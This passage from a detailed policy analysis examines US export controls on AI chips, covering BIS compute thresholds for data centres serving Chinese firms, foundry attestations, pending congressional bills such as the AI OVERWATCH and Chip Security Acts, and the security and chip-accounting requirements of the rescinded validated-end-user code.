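12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758

An operator would cross the threshold with its 759th H200. H200s usually come eight to a server, so that many would fill 95 servers, which would fit in a few dozen racks at most. Nvidia's faster B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so 334 of them are enough.

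The hundred servers in the Malaysian example contain 800 chips, with a total TPP of about 12,660,000. Renting all of them to Chinese companies would put the operator over the threshold, but keeping six servers for other customers would bring it under, because the remaining 752 chips total about 11,900,000 TPP. The threshold applies to the computing power that Chinese companies receive, so a much larger data centre could also stay below it by limiting their share.

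An operator can't get below the threshold simply by spreading its chips over several buildings, because the rule adds up the computing power of "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The firm advises companies with several sites to consider keeping the machines that serve Chinese customers separate from the rest. On this description, however, a Chinese company could rent 700 H200s from each of three unrelated providers, for a total of 2,100. Each provider could truthfully say it was below the threshold, and none would necessarily know about the other two.

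The rule is less clear about how to count several Chinese customers of one provider. BIS's summary of the rule refers to computing power supplied to "companies", but its explanation refers to "an entity". If two unrelated Chinese firms each rent 500 H200s, neither exceeds 12,000,000 TPP alone, but together they have about 15,800,000. A cautious operator would count them together. Morrison Foerster considers the threshold and the method of aggregation important for companies to address in their comments to BIS.

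TPP is also a measure of speed, so the threshold limits how many chips a customer can use at once, but not how long it can use them. A customer with 700 H200s for a year gets far more computing done than one with 800 for a weekend, but only the second exceeds the threshold.

If a data centre that bought its chips legally years ago takes on enough Chinese business to cross the threshold, the owner, the operator or another party making the transfer must get a licence. This is sensible, since the original seller can't control which customers the data centre accepts. Whether the seller needs a licence depends on what it knew when it shipped the chips.

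Morrison Foerster explain that under the November rule, the usual allowance for small amounts of American content doesn't apply if the parties know about the forbidden data-centre use. Covered American chips then remain subject to the controls even after a foreign company has built them into a server.

Data centres that were already above the threshold when BIS published the rule have 90 days from November 19, 2026, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to keep serving the same customers. BIS says those that miss the deadline "face future export restrictions". This could be a serious threat to a company that needs to buy new chips every few years, but much less of one to a company that plans to run its current machines until they wear out.

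The licence requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. BIS considers them less of a threat to national security. According to EconoTimes, the exemption covers only computing that customers use exclusively for this purpose, and it also depends on reporting. Exclusive use may be hard to verify, because a chip that ranks videos can later be used to train a language model.

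### What foundries report about chip designers

A Chinese company that can't buy an H200 may order a similar chip from a foundry and describe it as a slower one. BIS's January 2025 rule addresses this risk by presuming that advanced logic chips are controlled data-centre chips.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) explained why it no longer wanted foundries to rely on a customer's own description of a chip. A contract may forbid the foundry to analyse the design file, and even a foundry that can study the file may struggle to work out the chip's performance from it. If another company packages the chip, the foundry may not see the finished product. BIS had earlier told foundries to be suspicious of products with high-bandwidth memory and more than 50 billion transistors. It then found that chips with fewer transistors could still exceed the limits, so a designer could avoid suspicion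 by staying just under 50 billion.

BIS therefore chose facts that manufacturers can check. A foundry knows which process generation it used, and it can work out the transistor count with the packaging company. A foundry's attestation about transistors is much more reliable than a distributor's certificate about a distant data centre, because the foundry is describing something it made.

A designer with "approved" or "authorised" status can still vouch for a chip's performance. Approved designers have applied to BIS and been accepted by a government committee. Authorised designers have not yet completed this process. They must have their headquarters in Taiwan or in a country on one of two lists of American partners, and neither they nor their ultimate parent may be located in China, Macau or another D:5 country. They must also agree to give the foundry certain information about themselves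 and their transactions, which the foundry must report to BIS.

These reports are meant to cover newer customers, which BIS considers more likely to divert chips. The foundry reports what the designer tells it, so a front company could lie to a foundry just as it could lie to a distributor. But because all the reports go to BIS, it might notice if the same people approach two foundries under different company names, whereas each foundry sees only its own customer.

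Authorised status has become temporary. Until April 13, 2026, a designer needed only to meet the conditions and agree to supply the information. After that date, it must also have applied for approval, and it loses authorised status 180 days after applying. A designer that applied on April 13 would have lost the status on October 10 unless BIS had approved it by then. The time limit prevents a company from staying in the less thoroughly vetted group indefinitely, but it could also penalise an honest designer if the committee is slow.

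The November 2026 rule tightened the system again for designers that are neither approved nor authorised. The foundry and packager now have fewer ways to rebut the presumption, depending on where the designer or its ultimate parent is based. BIS aimed the change at designers in places where AI chips need a licence, and said it would give the government "critical oversight" of companies that use chip factories in third countries. A start-up based where AI chips need a licence may no longer be able to rely on its manufacturer's transistor count and may need approval from BIS.

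### How often each duty applies

None of these rules requires a chip seller to certify each year that its past sales and its customers' security are in order. The H200 certification is part of a licence application, and the laboratory's certificate covers a shipment. Exporters and foundries may have to keep reporting for as long as the business continues, but their reports are tied to particular exemptions and customers.

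| Duty | Who owes it | When it applies | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine-part certification for H200-class chips | The applicant for a licence to export to China or Macau | Each application, with filing before export at the latest | BIS, by methods it chooses |
| Laboratory certificate for H200-class chips | The laboratory signs it and the exporter submits it | Every shipment, usually by sample | An independent American laboratory |
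| Licence for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | The exporter, reexporter or transferor | Before shipment or transfer | BIS, when it reviews the application |
| Report on an American-headquartered recipient in those countries | The exporter, reexporter or transferor | When a sale relies on the exemption | The seller judges whether the recipient qualifies, and BIS can investigate |
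| Licence for a data centre serving Chinese companies above 12,000,000 TPP | The seller or, after a change of use, the owner, operator or other transferor | Before shipment or the change of use. Existing data centres have until February 17, 2027 | BIS, when it reviews the application |
| Report on commercial recommender systems | The party relying on the exemption | When it relies on the exemption | BIS can investigate |
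| Attestation of a low transistor count | The foundry or an approved packager | When it uses the count to rebut the presumption | The foundry and packager can compare their information |
| Report on an authorised designer | The designer supplies the information and the foundry reports it | When the foundry relies on the designer's authorised status | BIS |
| Notice that a certified fact has changed | Whoever made the earlier statement to BIS | Immediately on learning of the change | BIS, if it receives the notice or finds out another way |

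## The annual audit or attestation drafted in Congress

A bill before Congress, the Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act*, includes an annual duty. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced it in 2026 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. The bill would mainly restrict sales of AI chips to "countries of concern", which are China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and any other D:5 country that the Secretary of State designates. It would also exempt companies that it calls trusted United States persons, letting them install chips in most other countries without a licence in return for meeting "annual audit or attestation requirements".

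### What a trusted company would have to do

The exemption removes the licence requirements in sections 742.6 and 744.23 of the EAR. The chips can't go to Macau, Hong Kong or a D:5 country, and once they are running they must stay under the "ownership and control" of a trusted company or its subsidiary. Other EAR licence requirements, such as those for organisations on the Entity List, would still apply.

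The exemption applies even to the fastest chips, because it applies to all "covered" chips and these include the "restricted" class, which has a TPP of 21,000 or more. The bill orders BIS to refuse every licence to sell restricted chips to Chinese companies, but a trusted company could put B200s, with a TPP of about 36,000, in its own data centre in Malaysia without a licence.

BIS would have 90 days from enactment to consult the public, write the standards and set up a process for approving companies. That is very little time, since BIS is giving the public about two months just to comment on its November 2026 rule.

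The bill requires a trusted company to establish "reasonable security standards" for physical security, cybersecurity, remote access, and the repair and disposal of chips. Repair and disposal matter because broken or worn-out chips legitimately leave the building, and a thief could pass off a working chip as one of them. The bill doesn't name any existing standard. BIS could write a detailed minimum, or let each company write its own standards and then judge whether they are reasonable. Under the second approach, two companies could truthfully attest that they had met their standards even though one guarded its chips much better than the other.

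A trusted company also may not transfer or install a majority of its total TPP outside the United States. If it has 100,000 H100s at home, it can have another 100,000 abroad. If it uses B200s abroad, the limit is lower:

100,000 × 15,824 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 44,000

The limit is less clear when a company retires old chips. Suppose it has 100,000 H100s at home and 100,000 abroad, and it scraps 20,000 at home. Most of its computing power is now abroad, although it hasn't shipped anything. Since the bill forbids the company to "transfer or install" a majority abroad, it may still be complying until its next foreign shipment. An auditor would need the date of each installation to check whether it complied.

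Investors from countries of concern may hold no more than 10 percent of the company, directly or indirectly. The word "aggregate" in this clause suggests BIS would add their holdings together. If a Chinese investor owns 40 percent of a fund that owns 20 percent of a cloud company, the investor indirectly holds 8 percent. The cloud company will know about the fund but may not know who invested in it. Shares in a listed company change hands every day, so an annual attestation about ownership could be out of date within a week.

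Under the remaining standards, the company must have "robust know-your-customer standards", which the bill does not define, and BIS must include a preference for buying chips from factories that support American semiconductor manufacturing. The annual audit or attestation covers security, the limit on computing power abroad, ownership and know-your-customer standards, but not the factory preference.

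### What the word "or" leaves to the regulator

BIS could satisfy the bill's wording with a demanding check or a very light one. It could require an independent auditor to visit data centres, count chips by serial number, read a sample of customer files and send the findings to the government. Or it could ask an executive to sign a one-page statement each year that the company complies. It could also let each company choose, and most would presumably choose the signed statement because it is cheaper.

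The bill doesn't define "audit" or "attestation", so a company's internal auditors might be able to do the audit. BIS would have to decide how many sites an auditor visits and what evidence an executive needs before signing. It would also have to decide what happens to a company that fails, since the bill requires a process for approving trusted companies but doesn't mention one for removing them.

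The purpose of the requirements must be "to ensure compliance", and someone could argue that a signature without supporting evidence does little to ensure it. But that argument might not succeed in court, because judicial review in this field is limited.

Allowing both methods is sensible because some requirements are easier to check from records than others. A company can calculate its share of TPP abroad from its own inventory, so a signed calculation may be enough if BIS can ask for the records. For security and KYC, an auditor has to visit a building to see whether the cameras work and read customer files to see whether anyone asked the necessary questions. BIS could require attestations for the computing limit and audits for security and KYC, but the bill would not oblige it to.

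### Cloud operators and their suppliers

The annual duty would fall on the company that owns and controls the chips while they are running, which would usually be an American cloud company. A chip designer or server maker that sells its products outright gives up ownership, so it would have nothing to audit under this clause.

The seller could still benefit, because the exemption depends on who will own the chips, not on who ships them. The exemption does not apply if the Texas server maker sells a hundred servers to a Malaysian-owned company. But if it sells them to the Malaysian subsidiary of a trusted American cloud company, it can ship them without a licence under the two sections. The cloud company must then arrange the annual audit or attestation, and the server maker has no annual duty.

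Tom's Hardware's *Congress wants veto power over Trump administration for AI chip exports* describes the framework as a way to govern who controls AI computing after a one-time sale. American companies could offer allies computing power as a service while the processors stayed American-owned. One advantage of this design is that the audit falls on the company that has the chips.

But a voluntary annual audit does little about outright sales to resellers and shell companies. Smugglers have no reason to volunteer, and the companies that do are probably among the least likely to smuggle chips. The audit would be more useful against remote rental, since a Chinese customer might use a front company to sign up with an honest cloud provider.

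The exemption may also be less attractive now than when Banks introduced the bill. Under the November 2026 rule, an American-headquartered company can receive chips in the five newly licensed countries without a country licence if the seller reports the sale. A cloud company that operates only in these countries would gain little by accepting an annual audit, though a company that wants to build in countries where it still needs a licence would gain more.

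### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would apply much more widely, to data-centre AI chips in any foreign country, whether or not an American company keeps them. It would require a "chip security mechanism" that helps show whether someone has diverted a chip. Two versions differ considerably on what a company must tell BIS when something goes wrong. One is a July 2025 draft of the U.S. House's *Chip Security Act* (2025). The other is the U.S. House's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Representative Huizenga of Michigan offered to the defence bill in June 2026.

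| Question | July 2025 draft | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Must BIS impose a duty to report? | Yes, within a year of enactment | No. Its final rule "may include" one |
| Who reports? | Anyone who received a licence or other authorisation to move the chips | BIS would decide |
| What triggers a report? | Credible information that a chip is in the wrong place, that it has the wrong user, or that someone has tampered with it | The mechanism fails to confirm that nobody has illegally diverted the chip to a "destination of concern". This includes cases with evidence of tampering |
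| How soon? | Promptly | After a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism |

A destination of concern is a country under an American arms embargo, or any other country that the Commerce Secretary adds.

The amendment is weaker than the 2025 draft because BIS could decline to impose any reporting duty. It is also narrower in one respect. If the Malaysian company passed some of its servers to another Malaysian company, the 2025 draft would require a licensed exporter that received credible information about the transfer to report it. Under the amendment, BIS might never learn of the transfer, because Malaysia is not a destination of concern unless the Secretary adds it.

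But the amendment could also reveal losses that the 2025 draft would miss. Suppose eighty chips in Malaysia stop responding and nobody knows why. The lack of a response is probably not "credible information" of diversion, so the exporter might have nothing to report under the 2025 draft. Under the amendment, failure to confirm the chips' location could trigger a report, if BIS chose to require one. BIS would then receive many reports about broken software and chips that someone had switched off, and its staff would have to work out which reports mattered.

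Both versions count periodic on-site audits or inventories as chip security mechanisms. An edit shown in the July 2025 draft changes the requirement that companies have chips "outfitted with" such mechanisms to "secured by" them. The new wording fits audits better because a visit can help secure a chip without adding anything to it.

Both lists also include location verification, in which a trusted server exchanges signals with the chip, and a periodic statement that all the chips are accounted for. The 2025 draft calls this statement a certification and the 2026 amendment calls it an attestation. "Periodic" could mean monthly or yearly. The Chip Security Act could lead to a signed yearly statement, a yearly count of servers or an automatic hourly check, depending on what BIS decides.

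Under the amendment, an American-headquartered company could use the attestation only if it could show that it kept continuous and secure control of the chips, including during repair and disposal. As with the OVERWATCH exemption, an operator could meet this condition, but a server maker that had sold its machines normally could not. The amendment would also accept an attestation from any other organisation that the Commerce Secretary considered reliable, which might include an outside assessor or a foreign data-centre company.

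The amendment's requirement applies only "to the extent consistent with" the Commerce Department's own recommendations, which the department would send to Congress within 210 days. The department could set different requirements for different regions or companies. It could also waive them to protect American competitiveness, under certain conditions and with 30 days' notice to Congress. The amendment does not direct the department to require a kill switch or physical changes to the hardware.

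Perhaps the most useful part of the amendment is an optional power for Commerce to keep a record of each chip's location and current user. Commerce could demand the necessary information from anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding or distributing the chips, whereas the 2025 draft allowed it to demand information only from companies with a licence or other authorisation. CNAS had found that nobody had a reliable record of who possessed exported chips. Commerce's record could fill that gap if Commerce created it and companies kept it accurate.

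The Commerce Department also drafted a rule that would have required licences for AI chips worldwide and provided for site visits, but it withdrew the draft in March 2026.

### American customers first

The GAIN AI Act, another of Banks's bills, would have required companies that wanted to export advanced chips to China or certain other countries to certify that they were putting American customers first. According to Briefly's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment*, chipmakers would have had to fill outstanding American orders and could not have offered better prices abroad.

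A chip designer can answer these questions quite well because it has the order book and the invoices. An auditor could compare the date of an American order with the date of a Chinese delivery using only the company's records. But such a certificate would be almost no help against diversion, because a seller could serve every American customer first and then sell its remaining chips to a smuggler.

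In 2025 the Senate voted 77 to 20 for a defence bill that contained the GAIN AI Act, but negotiators from the two chambers removed the act from the final text. The Office of Senator Jim Banks says in *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) that the act's core principles went into the January 2026 rule on H200 sales. They are easy to recognise in the rule's requirement that sales to China not make American customers wait longer. But BIS can change the rule on its own, which it could not have done with an act of Congress.

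### The defence bill for fiscal year 2027

Congress passes the National Defense Authorization Act every year to set policy and authorise spending for the American military, so lawmakers often attach measures that might not pass alone. The chip measures for fiscal year 2027 are now past the stage at which negotiators removed the GAIN AI Act.

A member introduced the House version of the OVERWATCH Act on December 18, 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence oversight of verified exports and restrictions on weaponizable advanced technology*. By July 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved versions of OVERWATCH, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act, according to *Tech* (2026), a news report that Banks's office reposted. The MATCH Act would press American allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China and does not deal with certificates from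 chip sellers. The technology industry strongly opposed all three bills. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, first signalled support for the chip measures on December 3, 2026, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

Five days later, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text, which combines the bill the committee approved on June 16 with the one the House passed on July 22. In the House, the text is the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House, 2026). It contains all three chip acts, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), which summarises reporting by Bloomberg.

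As of December 9, there were no reports that either chamber had voted on the negotiated text. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) reported in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that the House could vote that week. The House's July vote was on an earlier version. None of these measures binds a chip seller until both chambers pass the same text and it becomes law.

The negotiators seem to have changed the OVERWATCH Act substantially. Banks's original bill orders BIS to refuse licences for the fastest chips indefinitely. By July, according to *Tech*, a Senate version had shortened a two-year ban to 18 months. Banks now describes a ban of "at least 18 months", according to WBIW's *Banks secures inclusion of his Overwatch Act in NDAA* (2026). Chris McGuire, a former White House official whom Shepardson and Freifeld quote, said the ban would apply to Nvidia's Blackwell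 chips, which include the B200.

For less advanced chips, the Commerce Department would itself have to certify exports to Congress before approving a licence. In the bill as Banks introduced it, the certification covers national security, America's lead in computing power and the risk that the buyer helps a hostile state's military. Two committees would have to receive it at least 30 days before approval, with the licence application and supporting analysis. The December text, as Banks describes it, is closer to the January H200 rule. Commerce would certify that the exports won't reduce American supply, take foundry capacity, break the rules on who can use the chips and for what, or give unauthorised people remote access.

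Sellers of H200s already certify or confirm much of this to BIS. If BIS relied on the sellers' applications, a Chinese buyer's false statement about its remote customers could reach Congress unchecked. A government certification would therefore add much more if BIS had to check the facts itself.

McGuire also said the defence bill would make Commerce require a licence for remote access to AI chips. BIS's November rule already restricts some remote rental, but a requirement in law would be harder to remove.

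It is less certain whether the annual audit or attestation is still in the bill. Banks left the exemption for trusted United States persons out of his lists of key provisions in both July and December. Such lists are selective, so negotiators may have kept the exemption. The bill contains an act with the same name, but that alone does not show that the annual requirement survived.

The duty to report diversion is also uncertain. Shepardson and Freifeld describe new requirements for businesses to track their chips and combat smuggling. Congress could require tracking and still leave BIS to decide whether companies must report chips they can't find. If the negotiated text keeps the June amendment's deadlines and becomes law by the end of 2026, BIS would have to propose its rule by late September 2027 and finish it by the end of that year.

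## What physical security, cybersecurity and supply-chain plans contain

If Congress requires an annual audit or attestation, BIS will have to decide which security measures it covers. BIS has already written one detailed code for AI data centres, *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748*, a January 2025 appendix to the EAR. Its 19 paragraphs cover physical security, cybersecurity, staff, shipping and disposal. The duties applied to the data-centre operator, not to the company that sold the chips.

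The code was part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS never enforced and rescinded in November 2026. The rule, officially titled *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, set May 15, 2025 as the start date for most requirements and January 15, 2026 for the main security paragraphs. BIS gave up enforcement two days before the first date, but the text stayed in the regulations, and the law firm Pillsbury described companies as having to make "risk-based decisions" about compliance in the meantime. There is therefore no evidence of how well the code would have worked, but it shows in detail what BIS once wanted from a secure AI data centre.

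The code set conditions for validated end users (VEUs), companies that BIS approves in advance so that exporters can ship to them without a licence for each shipment. BIS started a general VEU programme in 2007, according to the law firm Nixon Peabody (2024). It extended the programme to data centres in October 2024 with *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization*, three months before the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS could have kept this simpler 2024 scheme when it rescinded the Diffusion Rule, but it apparently removed the whole data-centre framework from the VEU regulation, according to *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, an investment newsletter article (Gayed, 2026). That would leave the general programme, which BIS had already cut back in 2025 with *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China*.

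The January 2025 version had two kinds of approval for data centres. According to the US Census Bureau's notice *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES C76*, a universal VEU could build data centres anywhere outside Macau and the D:5 countries under a single authorisation. A national VEU was approved for a particular country. If a national VEU came from outside a small group of close American partners, its government also needed an arrangement with the United States.

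### What an applicant had to send

BIS's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 748* lists what a VEU application had to contain. Someone with authority to bind the company had to sign a statement on its letterhead certifying that the company would comply with all VEU requirements and let American officials inspect its sites. The company also had to describe the security of each location and summarize its information security plan, including how it would handle hackers, usage records, staff and incidents.

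A new company could qualify with a "credible plan" to meet the standards, while an established one could cite its record. But the code required approved operators to carry out their plans for secure operation, so an operator that ignored its plan would have broken both the code and its signed undertaking.

Parts of the application addressed specific ways chips could be diverted. The company had to explain why it needed each controlled item and how much computing power each use required, which could expose a buyer that ordered too much and sold the surplus. If a company asked for 10,000 chips but its projects needed only 4,000, BIS could ask about the other 6,000. Applicants for national approval also had to list their current and potential customers, unless a law prevented it. This could help BIS spot Chinese companies that planned to rent computing power abroad, unless they used a front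 company that BIS didn't recognize.

National applicants also had to explain how they could verify that chips had not left the approved country. BIS's example was timing signals between the chips and nearby secure servers. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers a server in Kuala Lumpur within 5 milliseconds, counting the trip both ways, can be at most 500 kilometres away. Shenzhen is about 2,500 kilometres away. Applicants had to give only an overview of their ability to do such a check, not a record of having done one.

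Under BIS's rules, a company that was denied approval faced no new licence requirement and could still receive chips under ordinary licences. An operator that found the code too expensive could therefore keep buying chips one licence at a time, under whatever conditions BIS attached to each.

### Physical security

The most obvious danger to a data centre is burglary. The code required either a guard patrol at all hours or perimeter sensors with a 15-minute response time. An eight-chip H100 server contains about $200,000 worth of chips, and a gang that knew the building might carry off several servers in 15 minutes, though it could hardly empty a hall. The code also adopted a federal standard that requires guards at the entrances around the clock, so an operator that replaced its patrols with sensors would still need guards. Another federal standard in the code required the operator to have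 people test the building's physical controls by trying to get past them.

The code banned windows in server areas because burglars could enter through them and people outside could watch the equipment and staff. It also borrowed three sections from the US Defense Department's construction standard for rooms that hold classified intelligence.

Operators needed software and hardware to "detect and defeat tampering". A thief might replace a working chip with a dead one so that the rack still looked full, or a technician might disable a feature that reported the chip's location. Detecting tampering is much more realistic than defeating it, because someone with enough time alone with a server can usually remove its parts.

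The operator also had to have procedures to prevent an armed group, a creditor or the local government from seizing its chips. A private company probably could not stop a government from taking its servers. The October 2024 scheme addressed that risk more directly by requiring the host country to assure the United States that the technology would be "safe and secure", as Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported.

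Beyond these fixed requirements, the operator had to analyse its own risks. The Malaysian company with a hundred servers, for example, would have to consider who might want its 800 chips, such as a reseller with buyers in Shenzhen, and how they might get them, perhaps through a loading dock with one guard at night. It would then estimate the probability and consequences of a theft. At $25,000 a chip, the company could lose $20 million. If it had good insurance, its own loss might be small, but the harm to American security would be the same. An operator that counts only its own losses will therefore probably spend too little on guards.

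The greater weakness is that walls and guards only help if the owner wants to keep the chips. Better guards would not have stopped the smuggler who sent 2,400 chips from Malaysia to China if he could order them to let the chips out. BIS needed a way to check whether the chips were still there.

### Counting the chips

Each February 1 and August 1, the operator had to send BIS a "complete facility-specific chip accounting" for itself and all its parent and subsidiary companies. It had to give the quantities and types of chips it had bought, moved and installed, and account for chips lost to damage, failure, relocation or resale.

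Read literally, the clause on installed chips covered only close American partners, so it would have missed Malaysia. A separate clause on total computing power did cover countries like Malaysia, and BIS presumably wanted a full count in both clauses.

Suppose the Malaysian company has grown and owns only H100s. Its count on August 1 might look like this, with invented numbers:

| Item | Chips | Evidence that an auditor could request |
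|---|---|---|
| Bought and delivered | 10,000 | The seller's invoices and packing lists |
| Installed | 9,360 | A count of the racks by serial number |
| In storage | 320 | A count of the storeroom by serial number |
| Failed and removed | 176 | Receipts for returns, or proof of destruction |
| Resold | 80 | The buyer's receipt and any authorisation that the sale needed |
| Unaccounted for | 64 | None |

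The last line is what remains after subtracting the others from the total:

10,000 − 9,360 − 320 − 176 − 80 = 64

The company cannot account for 64 of its chips. That is only 0.64 percent of the total, but the missing chips are worth about $1.6 million. They would fill exactly eight servers, which is some evidence of theft, because a thief would probably take whole servers, while a clerical error could involve any number of chips.

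BIS did not set a margin of error for missing chips. The operator had to notify BIS if "at any time" it had not met a requirement, but a missing chip does not prove a violation. A sensible rule would give the operator a few days to search, since the servers may be in a repair room, and then require a report on every chip it still could not find. A percentage margin would be a mistake, because a 1 percent margin would let an operator with 100,000 chips lose 1,000 of them, worth $25 million, in each reporting period without explaining the loss.

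The 176 failed chips also need checking, because a working chip labeled "broken" can leave the building with its paperwork in order. Suppose the company says it returned all 176 to the server maker, but the server maker received only 130. That leaves another 46 chips to explain, or 110 in all, and this discrepancy should trigger a report too. A dishonest operator could also hide the 64 missing chips by claiming 240 failures instead of 176, and its own figures would then balance. Only checking someone else's records or inspecting the broken chips would reveal the problem.

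The code did not explicitly require serial numbers. Without them, an inspector who counts 9,360 chips cannot tell whether they are the ones the company bought under its authorisation. The company might have borrowed some from another data centre for the day, or filled empty slots with older chips that look similar.

Counting twice a year would halve the average delay of an annual certificate, from six months to three, but that also leaves a gap. Under the November 2026 rule, exporters that use the exemption for American-headquartered buyers must report monthly, according to Gayed, with the first report due on December 1. Monthly reporting is better for catching smugglers, but an exporter's sales report does not show whether the buyer still has the chips.

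BIS also used the two reporting dates to check limits on where companies put their computing power. An American universal VEU could have no more than 50 percent of its total abroad, a limit similar to the one in the AI OVERWATCH Act. The code was clearer than the bill about a company that exceeds the limit by retiring old chips at home. The company would have had to get back within the limit by the next February 1 or August 1. Universal VEUs from partner countries could have no more than 25 percent of their computing power outside those countries, and no more than 7 percent in any one non-partner country.

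### Cybersecurity

The cybersecurity requirements started from NIST 800-53, a catalogue of security measures from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Operators had to apply it in line with FedRAMP High, the strictest level in the programme that approves cloud services for American government agencies. The measures include limiting each employee's access to what the job requires and running a centre that watches for attacks. They mainly guard against intruders stealing data, altering it or shutting the system down.

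An outside assessor had to attest each year that the operator met these standards. The assessor had to be accredited by FedRAMP and to have already certified a cloud provider at the High level. This was the closest the chip rules had come to the annual attestation in the OVERWATCH Act. BIS would not have had to rely on the operator's own assurance, though the attestation's value would still depend on the quality of the assessor's work.

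But the assessor's attestation did not cover the semi-annual chip count, which the operator could do itself. The NIST catalogue calls for an inventory of equipment and control over what leaves the building, so an assessor might notice that eight servers were missing. The assessor's job, though, would be to judge whether the company had a working inventory system, not to find every chip on the list.

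Much of the remaining code protected AI models. BIS told operators to give model weights and secret training techniques the highest security rating for confidentiality, integrity and availability. A thief who copies an advanced model's weights gets the result of an enormous amount of computing without needing the chips that produced it.

For the most advanced unpublished models, the operator had to keep the weights on devices that no other organisation used, so that no other customer could reach them from the same machine. It also had to examine every interface through which someone could access the weights, even indirectly, and limit the interface's output to what its legitimate purpose required. If the weights could still leak through an interface within six months, the operator had to restrict it to a narrow set of permitted requests, such as asking the model a question.

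Suppose the weights take up one terabyte, or a trillion bytes. Six months is about 15.8 million seconds:

1,000,000,000,000 ÷ 15,800,000 ≈ 63,000 bytes per second

An interface that could send more than about 63 kilobytes per second would need the stricter treatment. Streaming a film takes several times that. The danger is that a hacker who has already broken in could slowly send out the model weights in what looks like ordinary traffic.

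These are sensible precautions for a company with a valuable model, but they do little to prevent diversion. A smuggler can wipe the disks, unplug the servers and drive them away, and the chips will work just as well in Shenzhen. Conversely, a data centre might track every chip and still lose a model to a hacker. A certificate that a site has "FedRAMP High security" is therefore weak evidence that the chips are still in the building.

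Usage logs are more relevant because they could help expose remote rental. The operator had to record how people used its systems, including through other companies' interfaces. If a small firm in Singapore rented 700 chips for months and the logs showed that most of its logins came from Shenzhen, the operator would have reason to ask who the real customer was. But the operator would have to check the logs, and a careful customer could route its logins through Singapore. BIS could request the records, which operators had to keep for five years.

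Staff vetting addresses theft of both data and chips. Anyone who could enter the data centre without an escort had to pass checks against American sanctions lists. Under the code, operators "should" also exclude people who had worked for a D:5 government, its military or intelligence services, or an organisation on the Entity List. Former employees of ordinary Chinese companies needed extra checks on their continuing ties. Operators also had to run a programme to detect threats from their own staff, which could catch risks that a work history would miss, such as a technician with no Chinese connections who is in debt and accepts a bribe.

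If BIS or Congress revives the code, the rules for model weights will need rewriting because they applied to a category of models that BIS created in the Diffusion Rule and, as Morrison Foerster notes, removed in November 2026.

### Two meanings of supply-chain risk

"Supply-chain risk" can refer to equipment from forbidden suppliers entering a data centre or to AI chips being diverted from it. These problems need different precautions, because a company that refuses to buy from Huawei can still sell its Nvidia chips to a broker in Shenzhen.

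Operators had to show that they did not depend on AI chips or advanced networking equipment from companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. The requirement also covered equipment and services on a US Federal Communications Commission list of security threats, which includes Huawei's telecommunications equipment. A hostile government might use such a supplier to spy on the data centre, or to cut off spare parts and updates. The requirement would also have helped American chip companies, because an operator seeking approval to buy Nvidia's chips could not also have relied on Huawei's.

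The application required only a plan to "limit" such equipment, while the code required operators to show they had "eliminated" their dependence on it. It is unclear under either wording how to treat an operator with three old Chinese switches in a storeroom, since the operator has Chinese equipment but may not depend on it.

Operators also had to report investments and loans from companies in D:5 countries, which might use them to gain influence. Stakes in companies listed on a partner country's stock exchange were exempt, but only below 1 percent or $1 million, whichever was lower. For an operator worth $10 billion, $1 million is 0.01 percent of its shares, so it would have to report a Chinese company that owned that much, if it could find out about the stake.

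To prevent diversion, the operator and the "chip provider" had to agree on a shipment security plan. If the Texas server maker sent the hundred servers to Malaysia, the companies would choose vetted carriers, and each carrier would sign for the crates when it took them over. If a crate went missing, the signatures would show who had it last. Seals would show whether anyone had opened the crates, and on arrival the operator's staff would inspect and count the servers.

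If a server failed to arrive, the operator had 30 days to report the loss to BIS. The code did not specify whether the 30 days began with the loss or with its discovery. Either way, a stolen server could be running in another country long before BIS heard about it. A better rule would require a brief notice within a day or two and a full account later, much as BIS already requires of companies that disclose their own violations.

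A shipment plan cannot prevent diversion that begins after delivery, which CNAS found to be typical. The code addressed such diversion mainly through the chip count and a ban on unauthorised transfers to China and the other D:5 countries. A universal VEU also had to give BIS 60 days' notice before moving chips between countries. A smuggler would not give this notice, but if BIS later found the chips in the wrong country, it could establish the violation without proving anyone's intent.

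At the last stage, the code required verifiable procedures for wiping and disposing of old chips. Wiping protects the data's owner but also makes a server easier to sell. To prevent diversion, the operator would need proof that it had destroyed the chip or transferred it to a lawful buyer. The proof should include the serial number, because a certificate for "200 kilograms of electronic scrap" doesn't identify what was destroyed.

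### What a seller could truthfully certify

The code required operators to do all this in buildings that they controlled. A vendor would often have to rely on what the operator told it:

| Requirement | What a vendor could know itself | What it would usually learn from the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Guards, sensors and windowless rooms | What its engineers saw on a particular visit | Whether the guards are there on other nights |
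| Tamper detection | What protection the chip or server had when it left the factory | Whether someone has disabled it |
| Chip count | Which chips it delivered and which came back for repair | Which chips are still in the racks |
| FedRAMP High measures | Whether it has a copy of the assessor's attestation | Whether the measures work |
| Usage logs | Little, unless it also runs the cloud service | Who uses the chips |
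| Staff vetting | Whether it vetted its own visiting engineers | Whether the operator vetted everyone else |
| Forbidden suppliers | Where the parts in its own products came from | What other equipment is in the building |
| Shipment plan | Which carrier it used, who signed and what went missing | What happened after delivery |
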